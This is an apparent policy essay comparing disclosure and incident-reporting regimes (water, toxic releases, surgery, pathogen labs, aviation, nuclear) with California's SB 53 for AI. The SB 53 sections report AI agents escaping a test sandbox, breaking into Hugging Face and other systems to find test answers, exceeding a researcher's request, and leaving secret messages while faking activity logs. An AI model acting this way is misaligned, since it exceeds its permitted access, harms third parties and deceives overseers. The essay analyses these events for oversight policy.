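Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. Large suppliers had to mail it to every household, while small ones could publish it locally or provide it on request. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the mailing requirement cut violations by 30% to 44%. In their summary for general readers, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, they estimated a 40% to 57% drop in the more serious health violations.

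The researchers suspected that suppliers feared a political reaction. Households can hardly switch to another water company, and suppliers already had to report violations to the state, so they should have learned nothing new by compiling the same facts for customers.

A later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), supports the effect but not this explanation. It examined 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. Suppliers that had to publish their reports cut health violations by about 33% compared with very small ones that only had to provide them on request. The reduction lasted through all four years the researchers could observe. Mailing the report did not consistently reduce violations further.

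Baker and colleagues found no consistent pattern of suppliers improving more where residents were richer or better educated and so better placed to complain. Such a pattern would be expected if angry customers had driven the change. The researchers think it more likely that the yearly report made operators pay more attention to violations they already knew about and learn how to prevent them. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, observes that the reports had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use. This is consistent with an effect that did not depend on many people reading them.

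The 33% figure warrants caution. When Baker and colleagues left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, the effect disappeared, so larger suppliers may account for most of it. Federal auditors had also estimated that states correctly passed on only 76% of health violations. Some suppliers may have changed how they sampled their water to avoid recording violations. Earlier research had detected this practice, but the national data could not show whether it became more common. The researchers also tested whether suppliers had reduced bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which leaves more of certain chemicals that may cause cancer. Violations for those chemicals did not rise, but they were too rare for a firm conclusion.

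### Wrong figures in the toxic-release inventory

Government inspectors wrote the citations behind the mine reports and the press releases. In the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of pollution from more than 21,000 American industrial sites, the companies supply the figures themselves, and most estimate their emissions instead of measuring them.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these figures with readings from government air monitors. The readings did not always match the large drops in emissions that companies had reported. They also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural data sets, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Made-up or carelessly rounded numbers often depart from this pattern. The numbers reported for lead and nitric acid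 did, which suggested that plants were not accurately estimating their emissions of those two chemicals, though the test cannot show whether the errors were deliberate.

In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied the same digit test to lead reports from before and after a stricter federal rule of 2001. The reports became more accurate even though the chance of an audit and the expected penalty had apparently fallen. The researchers suggest that companies had set up better internal systems to comply with the rule, and that the public had become more worried about lead.

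For other chemicals, the errors remained large. ProPublica's *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels* compares companies' estimates with readings from temporary air monitors that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made 20 plants install along their boundaries. In 36 of 37 comparisons, pollution was higher than the estimates implied. Benzene, which can cause blood cancer, was 37 times higher at a plant near Pittsburgh that turns coal into fuel for steelmaking. A former EPA inspector doubted that companies were cheating, because nobody can reliably estimate leaks from miles of pipes and valves.

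Benzene concentrations at the boundaries of oil refineries began to fall sharply after the EPA required refineries to monitor them and act when they exceeded a set level. The rule combined public measurement with a legal duty to find and repair leaks, so the decline cannot be attributed to publicity alone. The EPA extended a similar rule to more than 130 other plants in 2024, but the Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the newer rule.

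A wrong figure can also be made public without anyone reacting. An earlier ProPublica investigation looked at a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, that reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Some of these compounds cause cancer, yet there was no public outcry and no enforcement. The figures were far too high because the company had counted chromium it bought, most of which ended up on aircraft or in filters. When the EPA asked, Boeing said the data were right, and it admitted the error only after a reporter pursued it. ProPublica then questioned other plants with worrying figures, and 29% of the 109 companies that replied found mistakes in their reports.

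### Surgeons' report cards

Accurate figures can do harm too, if people can improve them without improving their work. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients, first by hospital and later by surgeon. State officials adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can see risks that no database records. Surgeons could therefore lower their published death rates by declining the most dangerous cases.

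Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 patients each have a 2% risk of dying in surgery and ten very sick patients each have a 20% risk. Operating on everyone leads to 3.8 expected deaths, a rate of 3.8%. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the published rate falls to 2%. But if those ten each have a 40% risk of dying without surgery, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 5.8.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this effect among elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They followed everyone who reached hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated, so that surgeons' choice of patients would not affect who was included. They compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere.

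Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% healthier, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. Surgeons performed more bypass operations, but all the additional operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Some sicker patients did benefit from being better matched to hospitals, since more of them went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. But overall, treatment cost more and patients did worse, especially the sickest.

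Earlier research in New York had credited the report cards with dramatic improvements in care. Dranove and colleagues point out that that research counted only patients who had surgery, so turning away the sickest would have looked like better care. Their own results cover elderly patients in the first few years of reporting, and they do not rule out later gains as surgeons improved. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post that reviews this research, concludes that quality improvement and patient selection both appear only when report cards are public, which suggests that the same pressure produces both.

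### When publicity works

| Setting | What readers could count | Who produced the figures | Who could respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Serious safety citations | Government inspectors | Investors, senior managers | Citations and injuries fell |
| Workplaces | Violations and fines | Government inspectors | Workers, where unions were strong | Violations nearby fell |
| Drinking water | Breaches of legal limits | Suppliers' tests, reported through states | Customers, suppliers' own staff | Violations fell by about a third |
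| Toxic releases | Pounds of each chemical | Companies, mostly by estimate | Neighbours, journalists, regulators | Figures often wrong |
| Bypass surgery | Adjusted death rates | State agencies | Patients, hospitals, surgeons | Sicker patients did worse |

Publicity worked best where harmful events were common enough to count, the figures were hard to manipulate, and someone could act on them. AI and pathogen laboratories only partly meet these conditions.

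Mines recorded about 1.4 serious injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, so a drop of 13% was visible across thousands of sites. Catastrophes in AI or pathogen research are too rare for such a drop to be visible. By a standard statistical calculation, a researcher who compares two equal periods needs roughly 870 accidents in the first to have a good chance of detecting a 13% fall in the second. At one catastrophe every ten years, the first period would have to last about 8,700 years. Readers therefore cannot use a published record of disasters to judge whether a laboratory has become safer in time for the answer to help.

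Laboratories could publish counts of minor incidents, such as torn gloves, failed air filters, or AI agents that got past a restriction. These happen often enough to compare from year to year. But a minor incident is useful as a warning of a serious accident only if the two share causes. Fewer torn gloves may mean fewer infections, but counting them is little help in deciding whether a laboratory should be making a virus more contagious at all.

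Such counts also depend on how hard a laboratory looks for incidents. Anthropic found most of its models' break-ins by scanning its own test records, and a company that never scanned would have had fewer to report. If readers treat a high count as a sign of danger, they penalise the careful laboratory, much as New York's report cards could penalise a surgeon who accepted the sickest patients. An AI company could protect its reputation by skipping a test it expects to go badly. It could also keep a troubling model for internal use, for which SB 53 requires no public transparency report. Aviation avoids part of this problem by collecting pilots' reports of mistakes confidentially.

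Having someone else produce the figures would help with both problems. Inspectors could count failures the same way at every pathogen laboratory, and outside evaluators could choose the tests for AI models. But under SB 53, each developer sets its own danger thresholds and describes its own results, so its report is closer to the toxic-release inventory than to a mine inspector's citation, and is hard to compare with a competitor's.

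The people who would read laboratory safety records are also less able to judge them and act on them. A miner knows what a roof collapse means, but few people can judge whether a biosafety committee has required the right precautions or whether an AI test would expose a dangerous ability. Even specialists disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. Many of the people at risk from a pandemic or a cyberattack are neither customers nor shareholders of the laboratory, so they can't pressure it by withdrawing their business or selling shares. Others have more leverage. The National Institutes of Health can suspend a university's funding, and skilled AI researchers may be able to press an employer as union members did, because competitors want to hire them. It is unclear whether published safety records would lead them to use that leverage.

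Publicity depends least on outsiders when it works through managers' own attention, which Baker and colleagues think explains the drinking-water results. Having to publish a summary of safety tests could make executives ask why a test failed or why nobody ran it. That could improve routine precautions in both kinds of laboratory, even if few people read the summary. But an AI developer that pays closer attention to loss of control may find a problem it has no reliable way to fix, whereas a water operator has well-understood treatments for bacteria.

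## Duties to report accidents to the authorities

Some disclosure duties begin only when something goes wrong, and require the laboratory to tell a particular authority within a fixed time. Lawmakers have to decide which events trigger a report, how soon it is due, who receives it, what the recipient does next and what the public eventually learns. The trigger matters most, because an event that falls outside it doesn't have to be reported at all. Rules for pathogen laboratories usually require a report well before anyone falls ill, while American state laws on AI mostly require one only after someone has been harmed.

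### Listed agents in the United States

The US government keeps a list of *select agents*, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely harm health or agriculture, such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly oversee them. A laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of a listed agent must immediately notify one of the two agencies and law enforcement. It must also notify one of the agencies immediately if an agent escapes its primary containment or a worker is exposed to it. In each case, the laboratory must send a detailed form within seven days. Officials can then inspect the laboratory or suspend its work. The agencies publish yearly totals of these reports.

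The duty to report applies even if nobody falls ill. Texas A&M broke the rule by failing to report workers' exposure to the Q fever bacterium.

The main gap in reporting to the US Federal Select Agent Program is that the duty covers only the pathogens and toxins on the programme's list. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is not listed, so a laboratory does not have to tell the programme when a technician catches tuberculosis at work. Institutions with federal funding must separately report significant accidents with genetically modified material to the National Institutes of Health. No single American office receives reports of all laboratory accidents.

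### Canada's national count

Canada has come closer to a complete count. The country's public health agency launched Laboratory Incident Notification Canada in December 2015, and the system receives reports from every laboratory licensed to handle human pathogens and toxins. The duty to report covers nearly everything that can make a healthy adult ill, from common *Staphylococcus* bacteria to Ebola virus. Laboratories must report "without delay" through a website, and agency staff check each report. After an exposure, the laboratory must also send a follow-up report on the causes and the changes it has made.

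*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest figures. The system had 1,052 active licences that year and received 185 reports. Of these, 102 concerned possible exposures, and the agency ruled out 31 after investigation or because the law did not cover them. The other 71 incidents exposed 132 people. One incident led to a confirmed infection and two to suspected ones. Most of the remaining 83 reports involved no exposure. In earlier years, such reports usually came from laboratories that had unintentionally grown or received a microbe they had no licence for.

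The 71 confirmed incidents amount to 67.5 per 1,000 licences, up from 61.5 in 2023 and an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023. The increase over the average is not statistically significant. Laboratories, which could name several causes for one incident, cited human factors, meaning mistakes and shortcuts, in 62% of incidents, problems with written procedures in 38% and equipment in 34%. In a typical case, a technician examined a culture on an open bench rather than in a safety cabinet, before anyone knew that it contained a dangerous organism.

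A count can rise because laboratories report more of their accidents, even if they have not become more dangerous. The Canadian agency had spent several years explaining the duty to report through webinars, courses and inspections. In 2024 the median delay between an incident and its report fell to five days, the shortest since 2020, which suggests that laboratories knew the system better. Tran and colleagues also mention the return to normal working conditions after the COVID-19 pandemic, which would have raised the number of real accidents.

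Changes to a reporting form can affect which causes staff report. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) found in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* that human factors rose from about 10% of all reported causes in the system's first years to about 25% later. In March 2018 the agency added specific examples of human factors to the form, and the largest increase came that year. The new examples probably helped staff recognise their own part in an accident.

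One way to tell whether a rise in reported incidents reflects better reporting or worse safety is to compare mild incidents with serious ones. If laboratories are only reporting more, reports of mild incidents should increase while reports of infections, which are harder to overlook, stay about the same. But Canada has too few infections for this test. Balbontin and colleagues counted 361 exposure incidents from 2016 to 2022, with 10 confirmed infections and 15 suspected ones.

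Low counts are just as hard to interpret. Private companies reported an average of 11.5 exposure incidents a year per 1,000 licences from 2016 to 2023, against 107 at universities. But the exposures that companies reported in 2024 involved four people on average, about twice the figure for all laboratories. Tran and colleagues suggest this may be because more people were working nearby. The same pattern would appear if companies reported only their larger accidents.

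Canada's figures also suggest that other countries miss many laboratory infections. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a worldwide survey that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021, or about 14 a year. Canada has about 0.5% of the world's people, yet its confirmed infections alone came to about 1.4 a year, a tenth of that worldwide figure. The periods and definitions differ, but Canadian laboratories are unlikely to be so much more dangerous than others. Garbuglia and colleagues think the true worldwide number is higher because most countries do not require reporting. In *The Biosafety Research Road Map* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), a working group convened by international health bodies listed a global reporting system among its priorities.

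Canadian law requires laboratories to report exposures even when no one becomes ill, which brings far more incidents to the authorities' attention than reports of infections alone would. If the law had required reports only of illness, the authorities would have learned of at most three of the 71 incidents in 2024. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, examined records of 1,058 people exposed from 2016 to 2024 and found that 96.6% developed no infection.

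### The four classes in SB 53

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a *critical safety incident*, which is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury (the weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model);
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real and causes harm;
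- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Only the fourth class can apply before anyone is harmed. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would not have to report the theft under the first class until somebody was injured.

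Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unlike most of the law, these duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

The report can be very short. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents through the emergency office's website, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the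 legislature or the federal government. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary that combines and anonymizes the details.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. Under the two states' 72-hour deadline, which starts in January 2027, officials will learn of the same narrow set of events sooner.

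The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report *serious incidents* to the European AI Office without undue delay. These include a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious damage to property or the environment. Companies that signed the Code of Practice must report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

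The five-day rule applies even if no one is injured, so it appears to cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's computer systems. OpenAI has signed this part of the Code. The EU gained the power to fine developers of these models only in August 2026, a few weeks after such a break-in.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agent was responsible. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The National (2026). Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its models, including one it had not released.

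OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face discovered and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

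More incidents came to light over the following weeks. News reports collected by the AI Incident Database describe break-ins by the same OpenAI agent at several other accounts and services, including one belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a New York technology company. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had entered outside systems. Reuters then linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

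### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth class could have applied.

In July, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the fourth class applied and were unsure. They could not tell whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to finish the task. They thought the exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape or an attack on a real company. KQED instead says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The wording of the fourth class favours Arnold and Llerena's reading, since it excludes only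 tests meant to elicit the deception itself. The exception fits more clearly in a case from April, when an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sealed-off system because a researcher had asked it to try. However, Mythos also went further than the researcher had asked and reached the wider internet.

The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought an attack that caused little financial damage and no injuries was far from the mass casualties in SB 53's definition. One could answer that the models had carried out a cyberattack on their own, which the law lists as one of the routes to catastrophe.

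Evidence of deception became stronger after Snow spoke. In late August, outside investigators whom OpenAI had given limited access reported that its agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A falsified log is easier to call deceptive than an unusual way of completing a task. But the question of catastrophic risk remained open, and a company could still have argued in good faith that it had nothing to report.

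### Arguments for a narrow trigger and a wide one

A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the law's scope, telling Mission Local that it was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". One practical argument for this position is that large technology companies face attempted intrusions all the time, most of them unrelated to catastrophic risk, and officials who receive too many trivial reports may miss an important one. Another is that a narrow definition makes it easier to penalise a company that hides something serious.

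Critics answer that the present trigger mostly covers events officials would hear about anyway. Newspapers would report a disaster that killed 50 people long before a 15-day deadline expired. Arnold and Llerena add that a company must establish deception and increased risk before the duty applies, although officials may need the report to judge either. They would require brief reports of events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safeguards. Incidents in the narrow classes could then trigger more demanding disclosures.

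Voluntary disclosure has its own drawback, in their view, because companies that disclose attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the 10 August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Reports are confidential and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies have had nothing to report or have failed to report.

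California had earlier considered a broader reporting requirement. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to report certain events within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm. The events included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of controls. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Companies could still have disputed whether an event increased the risk enough to require a report.

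### Proposals to change the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development.

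Monitoring would help where a reporting duty alone cannot, because a company does not report what it has failed to notice. It would also cost much more. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warns that such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the staff and technology, though he accepts that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI said its own improvements had taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed research.

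Attorney General Rob Bonta's office investigated the attack while also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta sued in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had led to the attack. An investigation can uncover much more than a short incident report, such as OpenAI's reported admission of more than 80 losses of control, but this one began after other companies had suffered break-ins.

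Newsom responded on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI laws. They had to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those recently reported. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) named the Hugging Face attack as an example and noted that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The order did not change the definition, which would take an act of the legislature.

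### What a near-miss trigger would have caught

The table compares SB 53 with two hypothetical reporting rules. The first would require a report in California whenever a model reached a system or network that its developer had not meant it to reach, even if no one was harmed. The second would require a report of the conduct that OpenAI proposed monitoring.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's August wording | Near-miss trigger |
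|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, according to the emergency office | Yes | Yes |
| Hijacking of a German website | No | Only if it put confidential information at risk | Yes |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models | No | Probably | Yes |
| An OpenAI model that left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| An agent that gains internet access but does not use it | No | No | Yes |

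A wider trigger would have done little to speed up reporting of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI disclosed its part five days after Hugging Face's announcement, well within the 15-day limit. It would have helped more with earlier events. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity by its agents in May. If that activity had met the trigger, a report would have been due by mid-June at the latest, about a month before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Officials could then have asked whether OpenAI had fixed the problem before it ran more tests. But SB 53 does not let the emergency office stop those tests, so the report would have helped only if OpenAI had acted on the questions or the office had found another authority that could intervene.

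The number of reports would depend heavily on how the duty is worded. Suppose five developers each had 80 loss-of-control events a year. That figure comes from OpenAI's admission, which may cover a different period. The state would then receive 400 reports a year, about twice as many as Canada's laboratory system received in 2024. If each report took an official two days to review, four officials could handle them.

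If companies had to report every small breach of a restriction, they could file far more reports. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like its break-ins. If one transcript in 100,000 contained a minor breach, Anthropic alone would file about 4,800 reports, and reviewing them at the same pace would take more than 40 officials. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues list the sorting of incident information among the choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risks.

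The form and timing of a report can vary with the event. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events. When a full report would distract staff from containing the problem, they suggest a simple notice first and details later. California could require prompt notice when a model enters someone else's system and a quarterly count of smaller escapes, perhaps alongside the summaries of internal risk that large developers already send. The count would need a common definition of an escape, and a minimum standard of monitoring so that developers could not lower the count by searching less.

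Companies may also look less carefully for problems if each discovery brings an investigation or bad press. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine their reports and remove identifying details, so that finding a problem does not lead to punishment. But officials who do not know which company had an accident cannot check whether it has fixed the problem.

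## Reporting mistakes in confidence

Many mistakes are known only to the person who made them. A technician who mislabels a vial, or an air traffic controller who lets two aircraft pass too close, can often keep the error secret. A legal duty to report does little if that person expects punishment or bad publicity. A *confidential reporting system* is meant to encourage people to report errors and near misses by hiding their identities and limiting punishment. Unlike most whistleblowers, people who use these systems are usually reporting their own actions.

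Making incident reports public can discourage people from filing them. In 1997, Denmark's aviation regulator had to release the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. Aircraft operators complained, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, by the regulator's Henning Christensen (2007). Flying is unlikely to have become twice as safe in two years, so the drop probably came from incidents going unreported.

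The threat of punishment cannot make people more careful about risks they don't notice, which limits the usual argument for punishing mistakes. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the psychologist James Reason estimates that aviation organisations which have tried to separate blameworthy acts from honest errors judge only about 10% of the acts behind bad events to be blameworthy. Punishing all of these acts would stop people from reporting the other 90%. Reason also rejects a blanket amnesty, because it would cover people who knowingly and repeatedly take dangerous risks. One way to draw the line is to ask whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, blame achieves little. Aviation specialists call this approach a *just culture*.

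### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots.

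The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots who reported their own errors were admitting them to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has collected the reports instead since April 1976, with FAA funding. NASA employed researchers who studied human error in flying, and it had no part in punishing pilots or investigating crashes.

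The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular that sets out the terms, invites pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers "or any other person" to report actual or potential safety problems. Reporters put their name and address on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how reports are handled. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days. If they find a hazard that needs attention, they send an alert without names to an organisation that can fix it. They may also telephone the reporter to clarify details, which they could not do if reports were anonymous. Afterwards, they return the strip to the reporter, delete the identifying data and destroy the original report. The most useful reports go into a public database without the identifying data.

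The reporter has good reason to keep the strip. Under the rule that governs the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the regulator may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against anyone. But the FAA may learn of the same violation in another way, perhaps from a controller. It can then still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

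- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the person learned or should have learned of it.

The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA may use what a reporter writes about them. Without this exception, a pilot could stop the FAA from using evidence of a serious offence by reporting it to NASA.

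NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and analysts had sent more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Many of the fixes are small. In 2023 Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway in bad weather. Another alert led the FAA to discover that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. Reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight. NASA could not order any of these changes. It can only warn the recipients, who decide what to do.

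### Denmark's reform of 2001

After reports fell in the late 1990s, Danish officials began to plan a new system. The head of the air traffic controllers' association explained on national television in 2000 why controllers kept quiet, and a parliamentary committee considered the issue. Parliament voted unanimously to change the law, and the new system started in August 2001.

Danish aviation staff must report incidents, whereas Americans may choose whether to report them to NASA. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), pilots, controllers and certified mechanics risk a fine if they fail to report an incident. If they report it within 72 hours, nobody may prosecute or discipline them based on what they wrote. This immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and breaching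 their confidentiality is an offence. The regulator publishes anonymised figures and analysis every year, so the public still gets an overview.

At Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators identify a person to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubtful competence. A controller may still have to retrain, or even leave the job, if colleagues would otherwise be working with someone unsafe.

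The year before the reform, Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports. In the first year after it, they filed 980, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. Reports of *losses of separation*, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so all the earlier reports seem to have concerned these serious events. Because these reports roughly tripled while the total grew 65-fold, most of the new information was about lesser problems that controllers had not been reporting. Pilots had reported more often before the reform, and their reports rose by over 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented to an international conference. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002.

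It is hard to say how much of the rise in reports came from immunity, because Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time and issued lists of events that each profession had to report. Either change could have increased the number of reports. The halving of reports after the disclosures of 1997 is better evidence that confidentiality mattered, because it happened before any of these changes.

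The reports also helped the regulator find a particular danger, as many described aircraft straying, or nearly straying, onto runways in use. Analysts traced the problem mainly to leisure flyers at one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded cases in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell each year, reaching 9 in 2006. The campaign may have caused the rise by teaching pilots what to report. The later fall looks like a real improvement, though pilots could also have lost interest in reporting.

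### Peer review in nuclear power

Unlike aviation's systems, which protect individuals, the American nuclear industry's system protects companies. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, a presidential commission urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The electricity companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards higher than the legal minimum. It also studied equipment failures and operating errors across the industry and warned other plants that might have the same problem.

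INPO has no legal power over its members. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, says it relies instead on tough language, numerical grades, confidentiality, conferences of chief executives, pressure from other companies and insurance rates. The companies' own insurer receives the evaluations, so a poor one can raise a company's rates as well as embarrass it. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls this "communitarian regulation" and considers it a surprising success. The title refers to the risk the companies share that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

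The public cannot read INPO's evaluations. INPO told the GAO that publishing them would make them worse, because plant staff would speak less freely and companies would protect their reputations by aiming only to meet the legal minimum. In March 1990, a federal court accepted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, could keep INPO's safety warnings confidential.

Secrecy did reduce what the public learned. The NRC normally publishes its warnings to the industry, and it issued about 90 a year at that time. About 12 times in two years, it decided not to issue one because INPO had already alerted the companies. In one case, NRC staff had drafted a notice about relief valves with wrong settings at three plants, then dropped it when INPO issued its confidential report. The GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections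 in 1991, though the NRC had cut one type of inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings even if INPO had sent the same information.

The objection is stronger if the regulator inspects less. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer government inspections. People living near a plant would then depend more on evaluations they cannot see.

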